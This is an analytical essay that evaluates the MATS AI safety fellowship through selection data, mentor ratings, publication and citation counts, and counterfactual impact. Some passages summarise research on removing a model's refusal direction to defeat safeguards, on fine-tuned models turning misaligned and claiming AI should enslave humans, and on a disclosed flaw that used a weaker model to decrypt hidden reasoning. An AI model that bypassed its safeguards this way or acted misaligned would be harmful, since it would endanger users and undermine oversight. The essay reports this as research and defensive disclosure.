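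Even these figures are too high, because the analysis tested its formula on the same fellows used to fit it, and a formula with enough predictors will fit some of the noise. There seem to have been five predictors for cohort 7.0 and nine for each of the later two. Nine useless predictors would explain about 14% of the variation among the 67 fellows in cohort 8.0 by chance. The usual adjustment for this lowers the three figures to about zero, 24% and 12%. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, an overview from the same analysis, lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts instead of 57 and 67.

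Human reviewers did better than a simple automated method. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores that people gave to applications explained 16% of the variation in cohort 8.0 and 18% in 9.0. An LLM's counts of the skills an applicant knew, had applied or had mastered explained 5% and 6%, about as much as random numbers would. This is not a fair test of the method MATS used in summer 2026, which also turned such evidence into detailed grades, because nobody had applied those grades to the older cohorts.

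The type of referee made little difference to mentor evaluations either. In cohort 9.0, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, against 7.31 for the rest, according to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. Having such a referee did not help predict the evaluations once the analysis accounted for human review scores. The analysis did not test what the referees wrote.

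The clearest result comes from CodeSignal's general programming test, which MATS first used in winter 2023–24 to save mentors the work of testing applicants themselves. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the next cohorts with enough data, 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 71%, 70% and 78% of the time, respectively. Among the fellows, however, the correlations between test scores and mentor evaluations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

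The first half of this result is less informative than the second, because reviewers could see the scores when they chose whom to admit. Among admitted fellows, the correlation across the three cohorts combined is about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to +0.05, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. The analysis includes a recommendation that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

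### How selection hides a relationship

That recommendation goes further than the evidence, because mentors evaluate only the people MATS admitted. Statisticians call the problem restriction of range. A test may separate competent from incompetent programmers very well and still say little about a group in which everybody is competent. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of test scores among fellows divided by the spread among applicants, the correlation among fellows will be about

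r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the test correlates with performance at 0.5 among applicants, and fellows' scores vary half as much as applicants' scores, the correlation among fellows would be 0.28. With 70 fellows, it could easily look like zero. In winter 2023–24, 15% of applicants and 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score on the coding test, so the test could not distinguish among that 40%.

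Selection can even make the relationship between two qualities negative. If MATS scored coding and motivation out of 10 each and admitted anyone whose total exceeded 12, a fellow with 3 for coding would need more than 9 for motivation, while a fellow with 9 for coding would need only more than 3. Among fellows, weaker programmers would then tend to be more motivated, even if the two qualities were unrelated among applicants.

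Something like this may have happened at MATS. The coding test's correlations with mission alignment were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, while its correlations with domain skill were all close to zero. This difference is also a reason to doubt that mentors' ratings reflect only an overall impression, although it is one pattern picked out of twelve correlations.

MATS could still use a coding test to turn away people who cannot program, but it has no good reason to prefer a fellow with a near-perfect score to one with a decent score. To find out how well the test predicts performance among all applicants, MATS would have to admit some people with low scores and see how they did.

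Medical educators have the same difficulty, even with much larger samples. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 graduates of American programmes that train doctors to do research. They fitted a model to 70% of the graduates and tested it on the other 30%, a stricter check than the one in the MATS analysis. Grades, admission test scores and time spent between college and medical school did not usefully predict how long people took to graduate, whether they later worked somewhere suited to research, or how much research they did.

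For 593 students at two universities, Brass and colleagues also had the admissions committees' overall scores, which took interviews into account. The scores did not help predict who would drop out or how much students would publish. Among the 255 who had finished all their training, even the number and prestige of their thesis papers did not predict whether they went on to a research-oriented workplace.

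Brass and colleagues suggest that the range of committee scores may have been too narrow, since everyone in the study had been admitted. They also think that publications depend more on the choice of mentor and project than on anything in an application. The comparison with MATS is limited because where someone works is a crude measure of their research career, and an MD-PhD takes about eight years. But the finding about thesis papers matters for fellowships because their organisers often cite good research as evidence that they have trained a good researcher.

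### What a mentor's reference adds

Employers in AI safety nevertheless give great weight to mentors' opinions. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and MATS published the results in 2026. They most valued having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Senior researchers have little time to supervise others, so a bad hire is a serious problem, and a trusted colleague can tell them how much supervision a candidate needs.

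This is consistent with the weak correlations. An employer who knows a mentor can ask how the fellow chose between two experiments and allow for the mentor's habit of praising everyone, neither of which is possible with only an average of four numbers. The employer may also learn most from the rare cases in which a mentor is extremely enthusiastic or has serious doubts, which have little effect on a correlation across a whole cohort.

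The interviews show what employers say they value, which may differ from what leads to good hires. MATS chose whom to interview, and it benefits if employers value the kind of evidence its mentors supply. Teichman described the results as a synthesis of impressions. Fellows' own reports offer some support. Of the 123 MATS alumni who answered a 2025 survey, 21 said a mentor's reference had helped them, though more named research skills (32) or a stronger CV (30). Satisfied alumni were probably more likely to reply.

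Employers also told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. This is a serious limitation for MATS, because a fellow who receives a well-chosen project, weekly advice and a research manager's help has few chances to show independence. Some employers wanted to observe fellows for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but would sacrifice the research.

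They also wanted mentors to write references in a standard form, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS already collects standard ratings, but only one of its four headings, research execution, resembles anything on that list. A fellow could get top marks from a mentor and employers still wouldn't know whether the fellow can work alone.

### Mentors' interests

A mentor knows the fellow best but also has the most to gain from a good evaluation. Mentors choose their fellows, so rating one poorly partly means admitting they chose badly. They also get help with their research, and MATS mentors in winter 2023–24 often named progress on their own projects as a benefit of taking part. When MATS asked these mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should receive support to continue, the average answer was 8.1 out of 10. Their endorsements helped decide who entered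 the extension, where many fellows would keep working on their mentor's agenda.

But mentors also have reasons not to keep or endorse weak fellows. Of the mentors Rocket and colleagues surveyed, 95% said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. Mentors who recommend people to colleagues have a reputation to protect. These pressures should discourage mentors from endorsing plainly poor fellows, but they do less to stop mentors from overrating a research agenda they sincerely believe in.

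The problem is worse when mentors judge motivation. In the comments on the retrospective, a reader worried that fellows wanted jobs at the leading AI companies for money and status. A MATS representative replied that mentors had given the median fellow 8 out of 10 for "value alignment", meaning commitment to reducing risks from AI. A score of 5 meant that a fellow "would potentially switch focus entirely if it became too personally inconvenient". Another commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at those companies or closely with them, and so had made the same choice that worried the first reader.

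MATS then broke down the scores by type of mentor. Mentors at the companies gave their fellows an average of 7.3, against 8.0 from other mentors. The MATS representative thought that company mentors might be stricter or might have had more fellows with weak commitment, and that both were probably true. The critic thought the second explanation much more likely. The averages can't show which explanation is right, because each group of mentors rated different fellows. If mentors from both groups had interviewed the same fellows, any remaining gap would have come from the mentors. Even that comparison would not fully answer the objection, because the two groups could share a mistaken view of what commitment requires.

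MATS could check some of its mentors' other judgements against what fellows go on to do. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation. "Could" is too vague to check, but mentors could instead estimate the probability that a fellow will do each of these things within two years. After a few cohorts, employers and funders would know whose 70% forecasts came true about 70% of the time, and which mentors overestimated their own fellows.

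## What publication and citation records show

On its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS reports 631 participants since late 2021, whose research has produced more than 220 publications, with more than 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. The page is undated, but it features a paper from 10 August 2026, so MATS must have updated it on or after that date.

The totals were much smaller at the start of the year. MATS reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37 in a call for summer 2026 applicants that closed on 18 January. In another version, MATS gave 7,800 citations and linked to a Google Scholar profile, which is probably where its counts come from. Over about eight months, papers grew by roughly half and citations more than doubled.

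### What a pooled h-index measures

The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, so five papers with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations have an h-index of 4.

When MATS had an h-index of 37, at most 37 of its papers had 38 or more citations. It now has at least 59 papers with 59 or more. At least 22 of these must therefore have gained 22 or more citations each since the call, or have been added to the list since then. New papers on a popular subject can collect citations that quickly, and if they explain the rise, fellows' research became much more influential in 2026. But MATS may also have added older papers that its profile had missed, which would raise the h-index without any change in the research's influence. MATS doesn't explain the increase on its home page, so the increase is weak evidence of better research.

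A pooled h-index doesn't show how citations are spread among fellows. MATS would have an h-index of 59 if 59 fellows had each written one paper with 59 citations, or if one fellow had written all 59 papers and the other 630 participants had published nothing. A pooled h-index also tends to rise as a programme gets older and larger, so a programme with 300 fellows a year will probably overtake one with 30 even if the smaller programme's fellows do better work.

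A minority of the papers received a large share of the citations. The 220 papers have an h-index of 59, so the 161 least-cited papers have at most 59 citations each, or about 9,500 in all. The other 59 papers must then account for at least half of the 19,000 citations.

The number of papers per participant is no better as a measure of success. There is about one paper for every three participants, but several fellows often share a paper, and many participants have only just arrived. MATS counted 527 researchers on an archived home page from mid-2026, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. It now counts about 100 more, few of whom could have finished a paper since then.

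### How many fellows publish

In the MATS selection analysis, *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* draws on a more useful record, a tracker of publications by fellows from cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. The analysis assigns each fellow to the latest cohort they took part in, so someone who did both the summer 2024 programme (6.0) and its extension (6.1) appears only under 6.1.

The table shows how many fellows had at least one publication in the tracker when the analysis appeared in May 2026. The last two columns combine each cohort with its extension.

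| Cohort | Main programme only | Also did the extension | Combined | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) | 44 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) | 35 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) | 16 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) | 7 |
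| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | No separate figure yet | 12 of 87 (14%) | 2 |

MATS admits fellows to the extension partly because their research is going well, so the summer 2024 figures don't establish that the extension raises a fellow's chance of publishing from 62% to 94%. The table would look the same if the extension had no effect, 57 of the 75 fellows would have published without it, and mentors and reviewers had picked 33 people, 31 of whom were among those 57.

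Fellows also choose whether to apply for the extension. Someone with a promising half-finished experiment has a strong reason to apply, while someone whose project failed may prefer to look for a job. The extension probably does help people finish papers, since it pays them to do so for months, but the table can't show how much. The gap in publication rates between extension fellows and the others was also largest in summer 2024 (cohort 6), at 32 percentage points, compared with 22 in cohort 5, 10 in cohort 7 and 15 in cohort 8. Across these four cohorts, 75% of extension fellows had published, against 60% of the others.

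Combining the two groups removes the effect of sorting fellows between them. About three quarters of the people in cohorts 6 and 7 had published something, but this figure does not isolate the effect of the extension or of MATS as a whole, because many fellows would have published anyway. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the best predictor of whether a fellow would publish was reviewers' score for the publication record in the application.

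That prediction was rough. In the four cohorts tested, a model using application data had a 72% to 78% chance, depending on the cohort, of ranking a randomly chosen fellow who had published above one who had not. Like the analysis's figures for mentor evaluations, these are probably too high because the model was tested on the same fellows used to fit it, and cohort 8.0 included only 21 of them.

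Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated in winter 2023–24 could write a first-author paper for a top conference. The tracker also allows a rough check on this view. Two years later, 65% of the fellows in the tracker from that cohort had published anything. The two groups differ slightly, and a fellow who could write such a paper may choose to do something else. Still, the share who wrote one is probably well below 77%.

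### Why recent cohorts look worse

Only 14% of the winter 2026 fellows had published, but they had had about six months to do so, against about two years for those from summer 2024. Many were presumably still working on their projects. (The count is 12 fellows in one table of the analysis and 13 in another, which makes no practical difference.)

Citations take longer still, because another researcher has to read a fellow's paper, do work that draws on it and release a paper of their own. Cohorts 6 and 7 had almost the same publication rate, but cohort 6, which ran six months earlier, had more than twice as many citations per fellow. The extra six months seem to have greatly increased citations with little effect on whether fellows published, though a few popular papers could also produce such a gap.

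A fair comparison would measure every cohort over the same interval, for instance by the share of fellows who published within 18 months of starting. By spring 2028, as much time will have passed since the winter 2026 programme as had passed since the winter 2023–24 programme when the analysis appeared.

Cohort 5 is the oldest, yet its publication rate is 12 points below cohort 7's, so time does not explain every difference in the table. With groups of 51 and 73 people, chance could easily produce such a gap. The tracker may also list some of cohort 5's most committed fellows under later cohorts. MATS had 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, but the tracker lists only 25 under 5.1, and some of the other 11 may have returned for another cohort.

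### Why the average fellow is not typical

The 26 people who did only the main programme in winter 2023–24 had a median of one publication and a mean of about 42 citations. These figures are not directly comparable, since a fellow with a single paper could have 42 citations. But the publication counts allow an estimate of the median number of citations.

Twelve of the 26 fellows had no publication in the tracker, and so presumably no citations. The median citation count for all 26 is therefore the average of the counts for the two least-cited fellows who published, which is probably small. The group had nearly 1,100 citations in total, an average of 77 for each of the 14 fellows who published.

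This distribution is skewed, with mostly low values and a few very high ones that pull up the mean, so a single paper can change a cohort's mean considerably. If one fellow from cohort 7 had written a paper with 1,000 more citations, the mean for all 73 fellows would have risen from 16 to 29. If three fellows had written that paper together, a tracker that credits each of them in full would have added 3,000 citations, raising the mean to 57.

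A funder should take exceptional papers into account rather than look only at the median. If a few projects produce most of the value of AI safety research, a programme with one great success and many failures may be better than one with steady, modest results. But the funder would then need many cohorts to tell skill from luck. A difference of 20 citations per fellow between two cohorts is weak evidence of skill if one paper accounts for it.

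### Four well-known fellowship papers

The fellows in the tracker had about 6,800 citations in total, even with shared papers counted more than once. That is little more than a third of the total on MATS's home page. Some of the difference will be citations since May or papers missing from the tracker, but much of it probably comes from cohorts before 5.0, whose fellows worked on several well-known papers in 2023.

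Two of these papers concern activation steering. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that they could change what a model wrote by changing these numbers. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The result is a steering vector, which they added to the activations while the model was writing:

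new activations = old activations + c × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

Here c sets the strength of the change. According to the abstract that MATS reproduces, the method could shift a text's sentiment from negative to positive and make it less toxic, while the model performed as well as before on unrelated tasks. The method needed no further training and could work with as little as one pair of prompts.

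Nina Panickssery developed the idea as a fellow in summer 2023, under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, she and her colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour such as flattery and the other not. Averaging reduces the influence of differences unrelated to the behaviour. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on computational linguistics. MATS reports that Panickssery then joined Anthropic and mentored later fellows.

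Later research shows that attackers can use a similar method against safeguards. They can compare a model's activations on different prompts to find the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and then remove it. In September 2026 Aashiq Muhamed, a MATS fellow, and two co-authors proposed a defence that plants a decoy signal for the attacker to find. It kept the success rate of the standard attack below 10% in six families of models, but attackers who adapted to it succeeded up to 65% of the time against one version of Llama 3. Papers that use steering to attack models and papers that use it to protect them both add to the method's citations.

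Hoagy Cunningham led another 2023 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features were easier to interpret than those from other methods, at least by automated measures. They also helped the team locate more precisely which parts of the model's activity caused its answers on a simple grammatical task.

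Other researchers built tools for this method and found faults in it. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in cohort 5.0, wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with sparse autoencoders. He later mentored *A is for Absorption*, a paper about one way the autoencoders' features can be misleading. Such work is stronger evidence of influence than a citation in a list of related work, though a well-studied method may still do little for safety.

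In the fourth paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues, including the fellow Daniel Tan, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, though even these sometimes behaved normally. When the user in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect did not appear, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

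*Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (September 2026), turned this kind of result into a forecasting problem. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a failure such as deception more common. Frontier models did poorly when asked directly, but the researchers' own system did well above chance. Using that system to remove suspicious examples from real training data improved models' behaviour on a multiple-choice test in most cases, although the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear. Later work of this kind matters most for a judgement about safety because it moves from a surprising finding towards something a developer could do about it.

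### How much of a paper belongs to a fellow

Fellows' roles in such papers vary widely. The table covers three of the four papers above for which MATS lists the fellows. It also includes a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

| Paper | First author | Fellows among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Hoagy Cunningham, a fellow | 1 of 5 |
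| Activation engineering (2023) | Alexander Turner | 3 of 7 |
| Sycophancy (2023) | Mrinank Sharma | 1 of 19 |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | Jan Betley | 1 of 8 |

Suppose each of these papers had 1,000 citations. An organisation that counts every citation in full would report 4,000. If it divided each paper's citations equally among its authors, the organisation's fellows would get 200 for the autoencoder paper, 429 for activation engineering, 53 for sycophancy and 125 for emergent misalignment, or about 800 in all. Equal shares are not fair either, because Meg Tong, the fellow on the sycophancy paper, is its second author and may have done much more than a nineteenth of the work.

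There is no standard way to adjust publication and citation counts. *What Does a Successful Postdoctoral Fellowship Publication Record Look Like?* (2018) describes disagreement over whether to give papers with more authors less weight, adjust citation rates, or exclude self-citations. It treats a publication record as a first glance at how a researcher compares with others in a similar area. Even that comparison requires care with MATS's totals, because they cover research areas that differ greatly in size and citation habits.

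### What older surveys add

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied, and 68% of them had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post (45%), so the 68% figure doesn't show how many had published peer-reviewed work.

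If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total. About 49 of the respondents reported a publication, so the true rate could be anywhere from 31%, if no other alumni had published, to 85%, if all the others had. It was probably not near either extreme, but alumni with something to report may have been more willing to answer.

The MATS selection analysis reports a survey from the third quarter of 2025 that distinguishes top conferences from other outlets. Of the 106 respondents, 64% said they had published something since the programme and 33% had a paper at a top conference. The results are also broken down by cohort, but the figures for single cohorts are unreliable. For example, all six respondents from cohort 5.0 had published, while the tracker shows publications for only 14 of 26 people.

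MATS also followed up fellows from its spring 2024 extension (April to July). About 75% had released their results as a paper, forum post or codebase. MATS also reports a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed papers, but describes it both as a share of all fellows and as a share of those who released results. If the second description is correct, about 43% of all fellows had a peer-reviewed paper.

The first reading fits the numbers better. MATS got follow-up information from 18 of the 36 fellows. If 14 of those 18 had released results and 8 of the 14 had a paper accepted, the share would round to 57%. No whole number of people out of 18 or 36 gives that percentage. So probably 8 of the 18 respondents, or 44%, had a paper accepted. The share among all 36 may be lower if successful fellows were more likely to respond.

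Most extension fellows felt that they had only begun to make progress during the ten-week main programme, and many had produced nothing they could easily show others until the extension. The NeurIPS deadline fell on 22 May, less than eight weeks after the extension began. A paper accepted there was mainly the result of about five months' work, so it is poor evidence that ten weeks are enough to produce one. Fellows were evenly divided among those whose output fell short of, met and exceeded their original goals, and publishing a paper doesn't necessarily mean that a fellow was satisfied with it.

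### Comparing MATS with AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp lists its results by project, so its record does not directly show what share of participants published. If a team of five writes one paper, the list gains one entry, while a tracker like the one for MATS would count five published participants. To compare the two programmes, someone would have to identify every team member and search for their publications over the same period, using the same rules for counting forum posts and software.

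Even a careful comparison of publication rates would favour MATS, because a camp participant spends about 120 hours on a project, while a full-time MATS fellow would spend about 480 before any extension. A lower rate at the camp would therefore not make it worse value for money. A funder would need to compare what each programme's useful research costs, which requires some way of telling which research is useful.

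### What peer review and citations can certify

An award is a stronger endorsement than acceptance by peer reviewers, because it means a committee thought the paper stood out from others at the conference. The ACL award is good evidence that Panickssery's work was an important contribution to research on language models. It cannot settle whether activation steering would make a more capable AI system safer, which the judges did not have to decide.

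Citations are evidence that researchers noticed a paper, but they may cite it because they use its method, test their own against it, disagree with it or need an example for their introduction. Citations are better feedback than attendance figures or fellows' satisfaction, because someone outside the project had to find the work worth mentioning. The publication record shows that hundreds of MATS fellows have done research and that other researchers pay attention to some of it, which is enough to reject the idea that MATS is only a "Club Club" in Wildeford's sense.

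Some citations of MATS papers come from within MATS. If each of its 220 papers cited five others by MATS fellows, 1,100 citations would be internal, about 6% of the total. Such citations can be legitimate, as when one fellow develops another's finding. But they do not show that people outside the programme value the work, and a larger programme will produce more of them. MATS could easily report its citation total without them.

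Popular subjects also attract more citations. A paper on language models has thousands of potential readers who write papers themselves, while a paper on how to verify an AI treaty may have a few dozen. If the treaty paper helped a government write a workable inspection clause, it could matter more than a widely cited machine-learning paper. MATS could compare each paper with others of the same age and subject, which would at least keep it from judging a field weak because it is small.

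To learn more about the safety value of a fellow's work, an evaluator could sort a random sample of 100 citing papers by how they use it. A paper that reproduces a finding, or uses a method to detect or prevent a dangerous behaviour, would count for more than one that mentions the work in passing. The evaluator could then ask safety teams at AI companies which results had changed how they train or test their models. This would take a few weeks and require judgement, but it would be closer to object-level feedback than a citation total is.

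In some cases the most important evidence would not appear in a citation record. In August 2026 the fellows Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer, with six colleagues, described a security flaw in the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning by returning it to users as encrypted text. The researchers fed the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company, and that model printed it in readable form. They recovered 182 passwords or other credentials and 367 pieces of personal information from about 315,000 encrypted blocks that users had left in public code repositories. They told the companies about the flaw and proposed solutions. If the companies have fixed it, the research has already protected people, regardless of how often it is cited.

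## How much would have happened without the programme

MATS fellows and their colleagues reported a flaw in AI companies' encrypted reasoning. If another researcher would have reported it a week later, their work gave the public one more week of protection, but if nobody else would have noticed it for two years, it gave at least two more years. The paper would be the same in both cases, so we can't determine from its quality alone how much credit MATS deserves.

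### The net effect as a sum

A programme's net effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

net effect = R + L − F − M − C

All five terms need a common unit, such as a year of work by a typical AI safety researcher.

| Term | Meaning | What readers can learn about it from fellows' papers |
|---|---|---|
| R | Research done during the programme | A good deal, including whether it is sound, new and relevant to safety |
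| L | Later work by people who would not otherwise have entered the field | A little, if good papers predict good careers |
| F | What fellows would have produced in the same months anyway | Very little, though their earlier papers offer a hint |
| M | What mentors would have produced with the time they gave | Nothing |
| C | What the money would have bought elsewhere | Nothing |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme spends $400,000, enough to pay five researchers for a year (C = 5). Its fellows do research worth three researcher-years (R = 3). Without the programme, the fellows would have produced one researcher-year of work (F = 1) and their mentors half of one (M = 0.5). If every fellow would have entered the field anyway, the net effect is −3.5. If one fellow enters because of the programme and stays for five years (L = 5), it is +1.5, and if two do, it is +6.5. The fellows'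 papers would be the same in all three cases, so reviewers could not tell from them which case was true.

A fellow who finds a job in AI safety does not necessarily add to L. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. Programmes seldom ask employers about this. The closest evidence she found was a statement by 80,000 Hours that, in 15 of its headhunting cases, the organisation hired a candidate it had not otherwise been considering.

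Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner, and less to recruit people who would never have come. The calculation should also count this earlier start, because a fellow who starts two years early adds two years to L. If AI is advancing quickly, those may be the two years that matter most.

### Fellows' and mentors' time

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS did not exist. About 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 13% would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

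More than a third of the fellows expected to do alignment research anyway, so F is not zero for them, though they might have done the research more slowly or less well. F is close to zero for a fellow who would have spent the winter writing ordinary software. But the question covered only one winter, and someone who expected to spend it at a technology company could still have moved into AI safety the next year. The answers therefore help estimate F but are little use for estimating L.

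MATS does not pay its mentors, so its budget does not include their time, though Kidd describes strong mentors as much rarer than strong fellows. In winter 2023–24 the average fellow reported three hours a week of communication with a mentor. For 63 fellows over ten weeks, that comes to about 1,900 hours, or nearly a full working year. This estimate counts any meetings that several fellows attended together more than once, and it leaves out the time mentors spent choosing applicants. If a year of a senior researcher's work is worth five years of a typical researcher's, M is about five researcher-years. The fellows themselves put in about 12 or 13 years of full-time work.

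When MATS asked mentors what they gave up, 74% of those who answered said mentoring took time from projects they also pursued outside the programme. If the fellows advanced those same projects, the loss is smaller, but some of the research in the fellows' papers would have existed without MATS, probably later and with fewer authors. A few mentors would otherwise have mentored in another programme. The Astra Fellowship was running in Berkeley at the same time, and a mentor who chose MATS over Astra added little to the total supply of mentoring.

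### What alumni think MATS changed

In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Thomas-Walters objects that this figure combines two quite different answers. About 49 respondents had published alignment research, so if the 78% applies to them, 38 people gave one of the two answers. If "probably" means a 75% chance that the work would not have appeared, and "possibly" a 25% chance, MATS would be responsible for between about 10 publications (if all 38 chose "possibly") and about 29 (if all chose "probably").

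Fewer alumni reported other benefits. MATS brought publication forward by more than six months for 10% of alumni and by one to six months for 14%. Only 8% said it made their publication "much higher" in quality.

Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, said that the organisation would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, thought that its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. An organisation that employs researchers for many years could matter more than all the papers from its founder's cohort. Founders know their own plans better than any evaluator does, but people capable of starting an organisation tend to find other routes, and these founders may not know what theirs would have been.

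Some alumni thought MATS had been bad for them in some way. One would probably not have gone into technical research without it, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. Another found the experience slightly negative and became less involved in the field. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those with bad experiences may have been less likely to reply, so such cases could be more common among all alumni than among those who replied.

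In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most significant finding, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but their answer could also mean that they found the mentoring valuable, since they were surveyed after the programme, when they knew what they had got from it. The result is some evidence that MATS made no difference to these fellows, but better evidence that it could have paid some of them less.

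In the 2025 alumni survey, skill was the most common answer (32 mentions), ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). These counts come from a table in the MATS selection analysis, but the accompanying text describes connections and a stronger résumé as dominating the list and skill as "named less often". The text is right only if one combines résumé, connections and references, which total 75 mentions, though some alumni may have given more than one of these answers.

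Alumni also named skill most often in the 2024 survey. Asked how MATS had helped them in job applications, 49% named better research or technical skills, 38% named credentials that employers could recognise, and 8% said it had not contributed.

The distinction matters for L because a fellow who has learned to design better experiments does better research wherever they work, while one with a stronger résumé may only beat another applicant to the same job. In that case, the field gains only the difference between the two applicants. Credentials can still save employers time, as Thomas-Walters accepted when a commenter raised the point. She suggested measuring the saving by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

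### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

The most thorough public attempt to estimate L for one of these programmes is a 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy. The camp's organisers commissioned it, as Arb states at the top. Arb names its own co-founder, Gavin Leech, as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced.

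Arb surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research (five in another part of the assessment). Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

To avoid relying on such a small and self-selected group, Arb also traced the careers of 101 participants from camps 4 to 6. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field. Excluding them left 8 people who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

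Eight out of 101 is 7.9%, and Holton estimated with 70% confidence that a future camp would turn 5–10% of its participants into new researchers. Even if Arb classified everyone correctly, the 95% interval from chance alone would be roughly 4% to 15%. Arb acknowledged that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may not have needed it. But the method also misses engineers and policy staff who never publish, and experienced AI researchers whom the camp persuaded to change subject.

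Arb then divided the camp's annual cost by the number of new researchers, assuming 100 participants a year:

cost per new researcher = annual cost / (100 × conversion rate)

The first four rows below are Arb's. The last two apply the same formula to the lowest conversion rate in the assessment, 1.6%, which Arb got by assuming that the four "pivotal" cases were the only ones among all 249 participants.

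| Annual cost | Conversion rate | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 |
| $60,000 | 1.6% | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | 1.6% | $188,000 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 uses only the two middle estimates. Arb compared them with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other risks, and calculated that the fund paid about $53,000 a year for people to build up their skills. The camp is cheaper than that throughout the headline range but costs three and a half times as much in the last row. That row is probably too pessimistic, because it is correct only if the camp changed nobody's career among the 225 or so people who didn't reply. But the conclusion that the camp is cheaper than a training grant depends on a conversion rate that nobody has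 measured against a comparison group.

The calculation also counts only money, not participants' time. If 100 participants each spend 120 hours on a project, the total is 12,000 hours, or about six working years. Many of those hours come from spare time and may displace no research, but some participants would have used that time to study or work on another project.

Arb said a funder could pay an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year or create a new one for about $40,000. It tentatively preferred the second option, partly because universities, companies or governments might pay for the new researcher's later work. If the same funder has to pay, creating the researcher and funding their first year of work costs about $120,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better the new researcher's project is than the next one the funder could have supported.

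In Arb's assessment, Holton and Yagudin declined to judge the quality of any research from the camp or its alumni. They explained that the alignment problem may have no solution and that it is often unclear how much a piece of work helps safety rather than making AI more capable. They relied on "simpler (though flawed) metrics" such as the number of publications, and treated a publication mainly as a sign that someone had entered the field, whatever it contained.

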